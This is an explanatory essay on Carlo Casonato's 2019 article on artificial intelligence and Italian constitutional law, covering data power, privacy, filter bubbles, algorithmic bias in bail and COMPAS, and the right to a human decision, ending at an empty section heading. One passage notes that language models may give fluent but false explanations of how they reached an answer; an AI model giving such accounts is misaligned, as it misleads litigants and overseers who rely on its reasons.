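# Carlo Casonato's 2019 article "Intelligenza artificiale e diritto costituzionale: prime considerazioni"

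## What is the article, and where does it stand among the first Italian writings on AI and the constitution?

*Intelligenza artificiale e diritto costituzionale: prime considerazioni* ("Artificial intelligence and constitutional law: first considerations") is an article by the Italian jurist Carlo Casonato on what artificial intelligence (AI) means for constitutional law. It appeared in May 2019 on pages 101–130 of a special issue of *Diritto pubblico comparato ed europeo*, an Italian journal of comparative and European public law. Casonato examines the constitutional principles that AI affects, including privacy, equality and democratic pluralism, and argues that the main issue is who or what makes decisions about people.

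### The author and the occasion

In 2019 Casonato was full professor of comparative constitutional law at the University of Trento and a member of the Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica, which advises the Italian government on bioethics. He came to AI partly through his work on biolaw, the law of medicine and the life sciences. In *Potenzialità e sfide dell’intelligenza artificiale*, a six-page essay from February of that year, Casonato (2019) observed that bioethics has dealt with the need to limit new technology since its beginnings. Almost everyone now accepts, he wrote, that something can be technically possible but unlawful, so the wish to keep a human role in decisions should not be dismissed as mere conservatism. In a note he suggested applying to AI law the features he had proposed for biolaw in 2017.

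*Diritto pubblico comparato ed europeo* began in 1999 and comes out four times a year. Rivisteweb, the online platform of its publisher, il Mulino, lists the May 2019 number as a special issue in addition to the four regular ones. The special issue celebrated twenty years since the journal's first number, as Roberto Scarciglia, a comparative lawyer at Trieste, recalled at the start of his anniversary reflections, *Su alcune questioni aperte nel diritto (pubblico) comparato*. Scarciglia also asked whether lawyers could study AI, or software that predicts court rulings, without colleagues from other sciences.

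Casonato sat on the journal's management committee in April 2022, according to Rivisteweb. His article was then the journal's most downloaded piece of the previous two months, almost three years after publication.

### The abstract and its vocabulary

In the abstract, Casonato promises to analyse "the main constitutional profiles of AI" (*profili*, meaning "aspects"). He lists big data, privacy and consent, profiling, democratic pluralism and equality, with real examples for each. His thesis is that the main issue of AI is the "decision paradigm", which he connects, as an example, with a person's right to refuse decisions made entirely by a computer, set out in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

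"Decision paradigm" is not an established legal term, and Casonato does not define it in the abstract. He was clearer in a December 2019 essay, *Costituzione e intelligenza artificiale*, where he singled out as central the decisions that significantly affect a person and their rights. An AI system may assist or replace the human who makes such a decision.

Constitutionalism is the doctrine that law must limit power so that people's rights are secure. In the February essay, Casonato writes that it first brought kings, judges and parliaments under law. He took up both aims again in *L'intelligenza artificiale e il diritto pubblico comparato ed europeo* (2022), where he set out to identify new powers to limit and new rights to guarantee. On this view, a technology becomes a constitutional matter when it gives someone, whether or not a public official, power over other people, or when it makes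 a right ineffective in practice.

Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data to infer or predict things about a person. The GDPR's list includes performance at work, economic situation, health, preferences, reliability, behaviour and movements. A bank profiles a customer when it uses a program to estimate from her spending how likely she is to repay a loan. It makes an automated decision if its computer then refuses the loan with no employee involved.

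Many such programs rely on machine learning. The programmer supplies thousands of old loans and their outcomes instead of writing the rule herself. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its estimates fit those outcomes, then applies the same numbers to new customers. In his 2020 article *Intelligenza artificiale e giustizia*, Casonato quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition that a program learns if its performance at a task, on some measure, improves with experience.

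Lawyers noticed a drawback of the method early. In the larger systems, no single number corresponds to a reason anyone could state. Casonato uses the term "black box" to mean that the input data and the result are known, but nobody, not even the programmers, can follow how the system got from one to the other.

### Ways into the text

The article is not open access, and only the University of Trento's archivists can open the publisher's file in its repository. Readers without a subscription have to piece the argument together from the abstract, Casonato's later summary and the pages that other scholars cite.

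The summary, Casonato's December 2019 essay, is by far the most useful and is free to read. He explains in two footnotes how it relates to the May article. In note 7, on democracy and popular sovereignty, he says that there, "as in other parts" of the essay, he condenses considerations he had argued more fully in May. In note 38, he describes the part on automated decisions as a condensed and updated version of what he had already written.

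Casonato says that the essay and the May article overlap on democracy and automated decisions. Privacy, profiling and equality appear in both the essay and the article's abstract, so they are probably among the "other parts", though he never specifies which parts he means. An overlap on employment is less certain, because the essay has a section on work but the article's abstract does not mention the subject. Casonato may have added it later.

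Casonato also updated the December essay. It mentions a one-million-euro fine on Facebook, reported on 28 June 2019, and cites a magazine article of 16 August, neither of which can have been in an article published in May. The essay is also half as long, 15 pages against 30, so an argument missing from it may well have been in the original. It is therefore good evidence of what Casonato thought in 2019, but weaker evidence of how he put it in May.

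Page citations are less helpful, but they show where the article covers a topic. Donati (2020), in an article also called *Intelligenza artificiale e giustizia*, cites page 102 in a note on what AI is, which suggests that Casonato dealt with definitions at the outset, on the second page, as he did again in December.

### The Italian debate of 2018 and 2019

Much of the discussion in 2018 concerned judges. Massimo Luciani, a constitutional lawyer, published *La decisione giudiziaria robotica* ("The robotic judicial decision") that year, and Casonato cites it repeatedly. In the December essay he cites Luciani, among others, when he names greater certainty or "exactness" of law as a possible benefit of algorithmic support for courts. In 2020 Casonato contrasted two views of the judge. He cited Luciani for the idea that a judge must guarantee the "exactness of the decision", and the American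 judge and scholar Guido Calabresi for the view that the judge's role is modest but creative. How much a machine can contribute to justice depends on which view a legal system accepts.

The judge Patroni Griffi (2018) argued in *La decisione robotica e il giudice amministrativo* that an earlier judgment differs from ordinary data about a past event, because it contains an act of will and because a judge takes in more and more facts while working out what a case consists of. If Patroni Griffi is right, a program that treats case law as a record of past events misses something about it.

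The discussion widened at a conference in Parma on 12 October 2018, whose title translates as "Artificial intelligence and law: how to regulate a new world". A selection of its papers appeared on 28 February 2019 in issue 1/2019 of *BioLaw Journal*, an open-access journal hosted by the University of Trento. The selection favoured papers connected to bioethics and biolaw.

The issue opens with *Il diritto verso "il mondo nuovo". Le sfide dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* by Antonio D'Aloia (2019), who teaches constitutional law and biolaw at Parma. He recalls that until a few years earlier, only a small circle of specialists had worked on AI and law, and some of them were seen as visionaries. His 29 pages cover liability for autonomous machines, discrimination, algorithms in trials, privacy and the democratic process. He notes that the experts then drafting guidelines for AI were mostly adapting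 settled principles of constitutionalism by interpretation. The question he calls most radical is whether artificial agents might one day need legal personality, which would make them holders of rights and duties.

In the same issue, Simoncini's *L'algoritmo incostituzionale* (2019) compared predictive algorithms to the oracle of Delphi, which in the tragedies is always right and never gives reasons. He wrote that whoever accepts a prediction without reasons ends up killing reason itself. His legal argument starts from an old distinction between the agent who acts and the instrument the agent uses. Technology had always counted as an instrument, but Simoncini argued that it was now becoming an agent. He examined COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to assess the risk a defendant poses, and the transfer of Italian teachers between posts under a 2015 law. He found the GDPR's safeguards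 inadequate, including the one he calls non-exclusivity (a machine should not decide alone), and called for a "precautionary constitutionalism" that would protect rights while engineers are still designing the technology.

Casonato's invited essay of February 2019 came last in the issue and drew the other papers together. In it he called for "a precise and direct human responsibility" and discussed the power of the few companies that control large stores of data. He welcomed AI as an assistant in many human activities but opposed letting it fully replace people in important decisions that involve discretion. From this he derived a right to decisions made with human involvement.

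Two of the May article's main features had therefore appeared in print three months earlier. D'Aloia had published a broad survey, and Casonato himself had sketched the thesis about decisions. Casonato's new contribution was to combine them, organising the material by constitutional principle, with practical examples for each, and placing decision-making at the centre. This arrangement is useful to constitutional lawyers because one technique can breach several principles at once. Profiling intrudes on privacy when a company assembles the profile, and it harms pluralism when someone uses the profile to choose which political news a voter sees. A study confined to courts or data protection would cover only some of these effects.

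Casonato also differs from D'Aloia in making automated decisions his central problem. In 2019, legal personality for machines was a speculative question, while automated decisions were already part of ordinary life and subject to a rule that Casonato could interpret and criticise. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

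The literature had grown by the time Casonato's essay came out on 19 December 2019. He could cite articles on automated decisions in public administration from the journal *Diritto pubblico*, and a set of papers in *BioLaw Journal* 3/2019 on the technical, legal and ethical sides of AI. He reorganized the subject under numbered articles of the Italian Constitution, diagnosed the problems, and then proposed new rights: to know the rationale behind an AI decision, to know whether one is talking to a human being or a machine, and to receive decisions that are not based on automated processing alone.

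## What does Casonato say AI does to power, privacy, democracy and equality?

Casonato deals with all four subjects across two other essays from 2019, published in February and December, before and after the May article. In both he starts from the quantity of data. The world handled almost one zettabyte (10²¹ bytes) in 2010, and a forecast he cites put the figure for 2020 at 44 zettabytes. No human mind can manage that much, so only AI can turn the data into usable information. Whoever has both the data and the AI therefore knows a great deal about everyone else.

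### Power

Casonato writes in the February essay that only a handful of companies manage this mass of data. Users strengthen these companies every time they download an app and sign over the right to handle their information. He compares the result to Leviathan, the absolute state Thomas Hobbes described in 1651, whose subjects give up their freedom to a sovereign in return for protection. App users similarly give up a growing share of their personal information in return for apps.

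The constitutional principle at stake is that power must be limited. Montesquieu divided state power into legislative, executive and judicial branches, and constitutional lawyers have built most of their safeguards around those three. Casonato wants to extend the safeguards to anyone who can collect and process data on this scale. He argues that checks and balances made state institutions stronger and more responsible, and that good regulation could do the same for AI rather than hold it back.

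All of this comes from the February essay. In the abstract of the May article, Casonato mentions big data but not the separation of powers, so it is unclear whether he repeated the argument there.

The comparison with Montesquieu is incomplete because the three branches can check one another, while a data company has no such counterpart. A court, for example, can refuse to apply a government order that breaks a law made by parliament. In February Casonato does not say which institution should check data companies. He admits that economic power of this kind is hard to locate and bring under national rules, and adds in a note that even the GDPR has not limited it.

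In *Alle frontiere dello stato costituzionale*, a lecture from September 2020, the constitutional lawyer Tania Groppi argued that companies that grow too powerful are a matter for constitutional law as well as antitrust law. She said they affect people as citizens, not only as consumers, because they influence freedom of expression, freedom of conscience and the way voters form opinions.

In his 2022 essay, Casonato still paired new powers with new rights. Casonato (2023), in *Unlocking the Synergy*, concentrated on rights, adapting two old ones and proposing four new ones, though he still warned that a few people could use AI to exploit the many. In 2019, he came closest to a concrete limit on the companies in his discussion of privacy.

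### Privacy

In the December essay Casonato calls privacy the AI risk *par excellence*. He describes how people leave traces when they search the web, pay by card, deal with a public office, switch on a television or walk through a city full of sensors. Each trace means little on its own, but an AI system can combine them into a profile that infers a person's health, income, education, sexual orientation, creditworthiness or even likelihood of committing a crime. The profile may turn up years later, when the person applies for a mortgage, goes to a job interview or stands before a judge who is assessing how dangerous she is.

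The law originally relied on informed consent, which required a company to tell people what it would do with their data and get their agreement. Casonato thinks this consent has become "knowingly uninformed", because everyone accepts an app's terms without even considering reading them. In his view, a rule meant to protect private life from companies has become their most effective means of entering it, since they can cite a tap on "accept" as permission.

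A footnote in the article describes a case worse than users not reading the terms. The Italian data protection authority found that 57 Italians had installed a quiz app called *Thisisyourdigitallife* through their Facebook accounts. The app then collected the data of another 214,077 Italian users, who had not installed it but were friends of people who had. Reading more carefully would not have protected them, because nobody had told them about the app or asked for their agreement.

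Casonato argues that the GDPR is a weak defence against AI because it still treats informed consent as the cornerstone of data protection. This is partly unfair, since consent is only one of six grounds on which the regulation allows a company to process personal data, and some duties, such as collecting no more data than the purpose requires, apply whatever the user has agreed to. His criticism is stronger where consent can remove a protection, as with the right to refuse automated decisions.

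Casonato suggests using the second paragraph of Article 41 of the Italian Constitution to limit companies that manage data, so that protection does not depend on individuals alone. The paragraph says that private enterprise may not conflict with social utility or harm safety, freedom or human dignity. For example, if a weather app sells its users' locations, a pure consent rule makes the sale lawful once users have accepted the terms. Under Article 41, Parliament could forbid the sale however many people had accepted. Some labour law already works this way, since an employee cannot sign away the right to a safe workplace.

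Casonato wants to avoid open paternalism, but he does not say where it would begin. Some people would knowingly trade their location for a free service, and a ban would also override their choice. It is also unclear who could enact the limits. Article 41 needs legislation to give it detail, and the Italian Parliament can legislate on data protection only where EU law allows. At the end of the essay, Casonato lists the obstacles, including private companies' dominance of the sector and the ease with which data moves across borders in the cloud.

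Two of the rights Casonato proposed in December 2019 were to know that one is dealing with a machine and to know the reasons for its decisions. By 2023 he was presenting them as new versions of informed consent. These rights help a patient whose doctor uses AI, but they do little for the 214,077 friends.

### Democracy

The profiles used to sell holidays can also be used to promote political candidates. Casonato describes how online advertising shows people offers increasingly close to their tastes so that they buy more. He argues that social media systems do the same with political information, sending each person news that matches the preferences they have already shown. Some of this news is true, but more and more of it is false and made for the purpose.

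Casonato sets this against Article 1 of the Constitution, which makes Italy a democratic republic and says that sovereignty belongs to the people. He finds four problems. First, people probably do not realise that their news is a selection, and trust the network to be complete and neutral. Second, they can hardly check whether the information is reliable, partly because nobody can follow how the system chose it. Third, the variety of sources shrinks, which weakens the "marketplace of ideas" and makes it harder to hold politicians responsible. Fourth, sovereignty would still formally belong to the people, but whoever could influence enough voters to change an election result would hold the real power. Casonato credits the first three to an article by Marta Fasan in the February 2019 *BioLaw Journal*. He also links the danger to Article 48, which protects the freedom and secrecy of the vote.

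Casonato fears that the outcome will be "bubble democracy", a phrase he takes from a 2017 article by Damiano Palano. In such a democracy, citizens live inside closed social networks, come to think their own ideas are the only plausible ones, and stop meeting people who disagree. Society becomes fragmented and radical, and popular sovereignty exists only in name.

Casonato's main example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used data harvested from Facebook, including through a quiz app. He writes of its "probable influence" on the 2016 American presidential election or on the Brexit referendum, and notes that the company admitted working on more than 200 votes around the world.

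The Brexit half of this has not held up. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office or ICO (2020), had been investigating the political use of personal data since 2017, and reported its findings to a parliamentary committee in a letter of 2 October 2020. The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, concluded that the company had not been significantly involved in the referendum, as Research Live's *Cambridge Analytica ‘not involved’ in EU referendum, finds ICO* reported. She also found that its methods were mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology", according to IIC's news summary *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020).

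Some newspapers and Brexit supporters took the letter as a general acquittal, and Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected. The letter only answered particular questions from the committee. It came from a data protection regulator, which can establish what a company did with personal data but can't measure how many voters changed their minds. Casonato's example fails for Brexit because the company hardly took part, and the "probable influence" on the American election remains a guess.

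Filter bubbles are easier to test for than effects on elections. *Dealing with digital misinformation* reports echo chambers among Facebook users in both Italy and the United States, based on likes, shares and comments. Such data can show that people gather around content they agree with, but not whether Facebook's selection of content made their views more extreme or people with strong views sought each other out.

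In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether bubbles drive polarisation in an experiment with 23,377 American users during the 2020 presidential election. They cut the content one group saw from like-minded sources by about a third and left the other group's feeds alone. If bubbles drive polarisation, the first group should have become at least slightly less polarised. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of the eight measures they had fixed in advance, which included hostility towards the other side, ideological extremity, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims.

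The same researchers found that most of what American users saw on Facebook came from like-minded sources, though only a small part of it was political. So Casonato was right that the bubble exists, at least on that platform. The experiment is evidence against his further claim that the bubble radicalises people, but it doesn't refute that claim. The participants were adults in an already divided country, their feeds were changed for one election season, and two thirds of the like-minded content remained. A feed might still shape a teenager over ten years. Some of the researchers also worked for Meta, which owns Facebook and has an interest in the result. But anyone who wants to justify a legal restriction on the grounds that feeds radicalise people now needs better evidence than Casonato had in 2019.

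In *Unlocking the Synergy*, based on a talk he gave two months after Nyhan and colleagues published, Casonato still describes the effect of the echo chamber as "progressive and radical polarization". But he adds a better argument, which does not depend on whether bubbles make people extreme. Profiling works from a "historical self", the record of what a person has already liked, booked or believed, so it keeps offering her more of the same. He proposes a "right to discontinuity", a right to step out of the bubble and meet something unexpected. Even a voter whose opinions stay as moderate as before has lost something if a company decides, without telling her, which other opinions she comes across.

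### Equality

Article 3 of the Constitution guarantees equality before the law and requires the Republic to remove the economic and social obstacles that limit it in practice. Casonato thinks AI can promote or undermine this equality, with examples from medicine and criminal justice. A hospital can use an algorithm to compare an emergency patient with thousands of earlier cases and reach a likely diagnosis sooner, and other systems help people overcome a disability. But he also cites research by Raji and Buolamwini showing that the accuracy of commercial facial recognition varies with a person's ethnicity and sex.

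Casonato's most detailed example in favour of AI is a study of bail in New York. A judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail, largely by predicting what the person will do if released. Kleinberg and colleagues took more than 758,000 such decisions from 2008 to 2013 and estimated what would have happened if an algorithm had ranked the defendants by risk.

Casonato swaps the two results in the main text of the December essay, though he reports them correctly in note 27. The main text says that the courts could have released 25% more suspects without more crime, or cut crime by over 40% with the same number of releases. In their 2018 paper, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of people in jail, or reduced the share in jail by up to 41.9% with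 no more crime. The error matters to a constitutional lawyer because the estimated gain in personal liberty is larger than the gain in public safety.

Both gains are possible because judges had released some people whom the algorithm rated as high risk and jailed others whom it rated as low risk. Swapping them would reduce crime without changing the number of people in jail. Alternatively, a court could release many of the low-risk people while keeping crime at the same level. Casonato adds that the algorithm would have reduced racial disparities.

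These figures estimate what would have happened if courts had followed the algorithm's ranking. Nobody can know what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers inferred it from similar defendants whom judges had let out. Real judges might also accept the algorithm's advice in some cases and overrule it in others, which could change the results.

Casonato contrasts this study with COMPAS, the American risk-scoring program that Simoncini had examined. He writes that skin colour has weighed heavily in some algorithmic assessments of how dangerous a defendant is. In 2023 he described how this can happen. A system learns the accurate statistic that African Americans make up a larger share of American prisoners than white people do, and wrongly treats race as a sign of danger. This can happen even if a programmer gives the system no information about race, since it can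 pick up much the same pattern from a home address or a record of past arrests.

Casonato also argued in 2023 that correct data does not guarantee a fair result. For example, suppose a program scores 1,000 people from each of two groups, and its labels are equally reliable for both. In each group, 60% of the people it labels high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those it labels low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
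|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 250 |
| High risk and reoffended | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 500 | 750 |
| Low risk and reoffended | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Did not reoffend, in total | 600 | 700 |
| Did not reoffend but labelled high risk | 200 (33%) | 100 (14%) |

A "high risk" label indicates the same chance of reoffending for defendants from either group. But a member of group A who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to receive that label as a similar person in the other group. This is because more people in group A reoffend, 400 against 300, so the program labels more of the group high risk. If the difference in the records comes partly from heavier policing of group A, the labels also reflect that policing.

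The New York study and the criticism of COMPAS are compatible, although Casonato presents the evidence as conflicting. In the New York study, Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with human judges, while critics of COMPAS compare one group of defendants with another. An algorithm can do better than the judges and still make its mistakes mostly at the expense of one group. Article 3 forbids discrimination, but it does not specify whether a court should prefer labels that mean the same for every group or mistakes that fall equally on every group. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a program that makes errors generally cannot provide both, and Casonato does not choose between them.

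Casonato sees the same danger in medicine, where he cites research on clinical algorithms that adjust results for the patient's race and may deepen existing inequalities. There is less published evidence of what he says about sex. Groppi links the risk of gender bias to the fact that most programmers are men, and soon afterwards cites Casonato's May article (p. 117 ff.) on the problems raised by sex robots. He left that subject out of the December essay.

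Casonato thinks better data is necessary but not enough, and in 2023 he recommended significant human oversight to catch the errors and discrimination that remain. The New York study fits poorly with that proposal, because the human judges' decisions in it showed the larger racial disparities.

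## Why does Casonato treat the automated decision as the central problem?

Casonato answers this most plainly in the February essay, where he writes that a society that hands a class of decisions to machines gives up making them itself. Rules about AI therefore also determine which powers are left to people.

Casonato makes the full argument in section 7 of the December essay, which condenses the May article on this point. There he asks whether an AI system should assist or replace the person who makes a significant decision about someone else.

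### The case for replacing people

Casonato begins with the opposing view of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002. In Casonato's summary, Kahneman thinks that personal history and affections fill human judgment with background noise, and that people decide first and invent sensible-sounding reasons afterwards. He thinks AI would judge better because it would be "noise free".

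The quotation comes from a talk in Toronto in September 2017. An edited text, Kahneman (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, goes further than Casonato reports. By noise, Kahneman meant that people respond differently when they see the same thing twice. He described clinicians who make a long series of predictions. A simple equation fitted to each clinician's judgments predicts the real outcomes better than the clinician does. Kahneman concluded that algorithms should replace humans "whenever possible", and that elsewhere people should try to imitate an algorithm.

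If a judge would sentence the same burglar to eight months on Monday and fourteen on Thursday, the sentence depends partly on the day of the week. For a court, this inconsistency is a question of equality, though Casonato does not treat it as one.

### Casonato's objections

Casonato's first reasons are technical. AI systems are unbeatable at some single tasks but far from matching the full range of human abilities, and they make obvious mistakes even when recognising faces or images. They are not neutral, because people choose their algorithms and the examples they learn from. And because the system is a black box, nobody can check whether it reached its result by sound steps. In the 2020 article, Casonato gives the example of AlphaGo, whose own programmers could not work out how it had beaten the world champion at Go.

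The point about neutrality only partly answers Kahneman. Casonato says that artificial thinking inherits the inconstancy of human thought, but the example of the clinicians suggests that it inherits only some of it. Suppose a judge adds three months to every foreigner's sentence, and also adds or subtracts up to three more depending on her mood. A formula fitted to a thousand of her sentences will keep the penalty for foreigners, which is constant, and lose most of the effect of mood, which averages out. There would be fewer arbitrary differences between sentences, but every foreigner would still unfairly get the extra three months.

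Casonato then concedes that technology may overcome all three difficulties. Researchers may develop "strong" AI, able to do everything people do, AI may start writing its own programs, and researchers may make machine learning understandable. He thinks a philosophical objection would remain, because some human qualities can have no artificial substitute. His list includes imagination, creativity, consciousness, empathy, emotion, curiosity, the benefit of the doubt and knowing that one does not know.

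Casonato gives little support for this. In a footnote he cites three physicists and a neuroscientist for the main qualities, but he doesn't give their reasons. Kahneman, speaking in Toronto, denied much of it. He expected robots to predict emotions far better than people can, and to be wiser because they would take a broader view. So far, both sides rest on expert opinion. This weakness matters because Casonato has already conceded that the technical objections may lapse, and only the philosophical one could then justify a permanent bar on substitution.

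Casonato draws a moderate policy from this. He thinks AI should assist people in a division of labour he calls subsidiarity, with each doing what it does best. A program can assemble a more complete file for a judge in less time, or compare a patient's scan with more cases than any doctor could look at.

### Where a human must stay

In February Casonato had proposed a test under which an intelligent system should not replace a human in a decision that has some importance for the person concerned and also involves discretion. Such a system may run a city's traffic lights, but a fully automated examination should not grant driving licences. The case for a human is even stronger in decisions about admission to intensive care, ending life support, gun permits, bail and criminal verdicts.

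Both conditions have to hold. The amount of a pension can matter a great deal to the pensioner, but a computer may calculate it if the law fixes it by formula. Even the driving licence is a mixed case. A computer can mark a multiple-choice theory paper without any discretion, but an examiner in the car has to judge whether a pause at a junction showed caution or incompetence.

The test applies only to decisions that involve discretion, and Parliament decides how much discretion anyone has. Parliament could therefore take a decision outside the test by replacing an official's judgment with a table of points. Italian constitutional law gives some protection against this. Simoncini notes that the Constitutional Court has repeatedly struck down rules that tied judges to an automatic result, including rules that made pre-trial custody compulsory.

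By December Casonato no longer mentions discretion when he defines the right to human involvement. He asks only whether a decision, public or private, affects people seriously enough that someone should review the reasons for it. This closes the gap, but it also extends the right to the pension again. In February he had acknowledged that the right would vary by field and that legislators would have to weigh it against safety, speed and cost.

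### Courts

Casonato thinks a machine would have advantages as a judge. Article 25 of the Constitution entitles everyone to the judge whom the law has designated in advance, and Article 111 requires an impartial judge and a trial of reasonable length. A correctly programmed algorithm could meet these requirements, and Casonato remarks that it would paradoxically look like the perfect "natural judge".

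But Article 111 also requires judges to give reasons. A black box cannot do this, so Casonato concludes that any system of automated justice would be in substance unconstitutional. In 2020 he answered the objection that the human brain is a black box too. The jurist Piero Calamandrei had called the reasons in a judgment a defence that the judge composes after deciding. Casonato accepts that the stated reasons may not match what moved the judge, but replies that others can still test them as an argument. A convicted person can appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, on the ground that the reasons are missing, contradictory or plainly illogical.

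This answer does not fully support his argument, because if reasons count even when the judge composes them afterwards, a language model that writes a coherent judgment has met the same standard. The Court of Cassation could check its text for contradictions too. Casonato requires an account of how the machine actually reached its result, which he does not require of the judge. Responsibility is a better ground for this difference. He writes that reasons allow judges to account for their work to the people, in whose name they administer justice under Article 101. A program is not accountable to anyone and has nothing at stake in the decision.

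He also doubts that an appeal would make sense. Sending it to a more powerful computer would mean admitting that the first one had erred, and sending it to people would mean admitting that human justice is better. The second conclusion does not follow, since a legal system might use machines for speed in simple cases and people for contested ones. His worry about precedent is more serious. A system that learns from past judgments will tend to repeat them. Common-law judges are bound by precedent but have recognised ways of departing from it. An algorithm in Italy would in effect make precedent binding without providing any way to depart from it. A defendant who had changed his life would face the same difficulty, because the program would have only his record as evidence.

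Casonato again grants that engineers and legislators could find ways around these problems, but argues that they cannot make a machine, however capable, into a peer. He is drawing on Magna Carta, which guaranteed free men the judgment of their peers in 1215. The comparison is loose for Italy, where most judges are professionals who were selected by competitive examination and may have little in common with the defendant. It works only if "peer" means "fellow human", which is how Casonato used the word in February.

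In the 2020 article, Casonato distinguishes between trial judges, courts that review points of law and constitutional courts, and also between the tasks they perform. He sees reading compensation for an injury off an official table as radically different from extending a right or assessing how dangerous a defendant is. He would consider letting the parties to minor disputes choose a more automated procedure, but fears that human justice would then be reserved for people who can pay. Since he also says that even minor cases should not be left entirely to AI, the choice he has in mind must be between more and less AI assistance.

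### The right to a human decision

Groppi attributes the "right to a human decision" to the May article, from page 127 onwards. The article ends on page 130, so Casonato seems to have built it towards this right. In December Casonato defines it as a right to decisions made through a process with a significant human component, and gives four grounds for it: people should receive decisions from their peers; algorithms still make errors and carry prejudice; someone has to supervise an opaque process; and it must be clear who had the power to decide and who answers for the decision.

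He thinks the GDPR partly recognises this right. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract between her and the organisation, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when she has given explicit consent. Casonato thinks the last exception removes most of the protection, given how people consent online.

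That overstates the damage. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the result. Casonato quotes the paragraph that requires this in a footnote to the February essay, but leaves it out of the December one. A customer who has ticked the consent box can still demand that a bank employee look at her refused loan. But she no longer gets human involvement without asking for it, and many people will not know that they can ask.

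Simoncini criticizes the rule behind Article 22, which he calls the principle of non-exclusivity, because he argues that an automatic system tends over time to take over any human decision process it enters. Following the program saves an official the work of examining the case and justifying the outcome, and it makes the decision look scientific. The person affected can hardly prove that the official relied on the program alone, because the official can always claim to have considered the matter and agreed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court used similar reasoning when it accepted a sentence that drew on a COMPAS score because the score was not the only ground. Simoncini would treat the principle as respected only if the human can give her own reasons for following the algorithm, or at least explain its logic.

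By 2020 Casonato shared the worry and warned that human involvement could become a formality. He borrowed the French phrase *effet moutonnier* (sheep effect) to describe judges' tendency to follow the machine because it feels safer than explaining why they didn't.

The two other rights in the December essay support this one. The right to an explanation would extend the duty to give reasons, which already binds Italian courts and public offices, to any private decision that affects someone's legal position. Casonato wants the logic of the decision explained in words an ordinary person can follow, and he does not accept technical difficulty as an excuse. He cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that for high-stakes decisions people should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes. On that view, a bank might have to replace an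 opaque system with a scorecard its staff can read.

The right to know whether one is dealing with a human or a machine has less to do with decisions. Casonato defends it because a machine may immediately send whatever a person tells it to the cloud, and because people who confide in a robot they believe to be human may feel betrayed. He also appeals to dignity, which only human beings have, according to a UNESCO report he quotes.

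### The objections in late 2026

In 2019 a system that recognised faces could usually do nothing else, but general-purpose models now write software, design proteins and prove theorems. Casonato's objection about narrow ability therefore no longer holds as he put it. The claim that machines cannot be creative also no longer holds, unless creativity means having a certain experience while producing the idea.

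His remark about silly mistakes has held up better, since models that do all this still fail at times on questions that people find easy. Kahneman's claim has held up less well because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time, while the equation fitted to a clinician always gives the same answer. A court that relied on a language model would therefore reintroduce some of the noise.

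It is doubtful that only humans are capable of "knowing that one does not know", because engineers can make a system decline to answer when its confidence is low.

The black box problem has changed least since 2019. A language model can give reasons for its answer, but it generates them in the same way as any other text, and they may not match the steps that led to the result. A litigant who asked for those reasons could therefore receive a fluent but false explanation.

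Two parts of the philosophical objection remain. The first concerns consciousness, which nobody can settle by testing performance. The second is the idea that a person should answer to other people for what she decides about them. Casonato's case is stronger if it rests on the second, because better models do not weaken it.

### Do human reviewers correct the machine?

The right to a human decision also assumes that the human makes a difference. In 2024, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals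 earned more if the applicant they picked had done well.

One group of 460 people decided alone. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" program that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate. They also showed both advised groups how each characteristic had counted towards an applicant's grade.

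The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory program as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the former. The fair program reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and the researchers found that people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. The study also counts against relying on a right to an explanation, because the reviewers had been given one.

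The result does not prove Simoncini's capture. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that reviewers followed the program's advice in 55% of cases. With two applicants to choose from, someone who ignored the program and tossed a coin would agree with it half the time. The European Commission's summaries emphasize different findings. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they followed fair and unfair systems equally. The two statements are compatible, because the reviewers relied on the program only a little and a warning that it was biased did not reduce that reliance.

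Casonato could reply that this was not the human component he asked for. The task was an online exercise with small payments for picking the strongest performer, whereas a judge in court must write her reasons and face an appeal. Simoncini's condition that the human give her own reasons would make the review more demanding, as would the training that Casonato proposed in 2020 as both a right and a duty for any judge who uses AI. The EU Policy Lab recommends similar measures, including clear guidance on when to override a system and continuous monitoring of the results.

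Only evidence can show whether such measures work. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine cite British child welfare experts who corrected mistaken advice from algorithms, but also failures of human oversight in policing, medicine and criminal sentencing. They argue that the law should require tests of human oversight. Casonato could accept that and still want a human judge, even one who caught no more errors than the machine, because he also wants someone to be accountable for the decision. But he could not then present human oversight as a remedy for biased algorithms until tests had shown that it corrects the bias.

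## How was the article cited, and what has the law done since with the right it defended?

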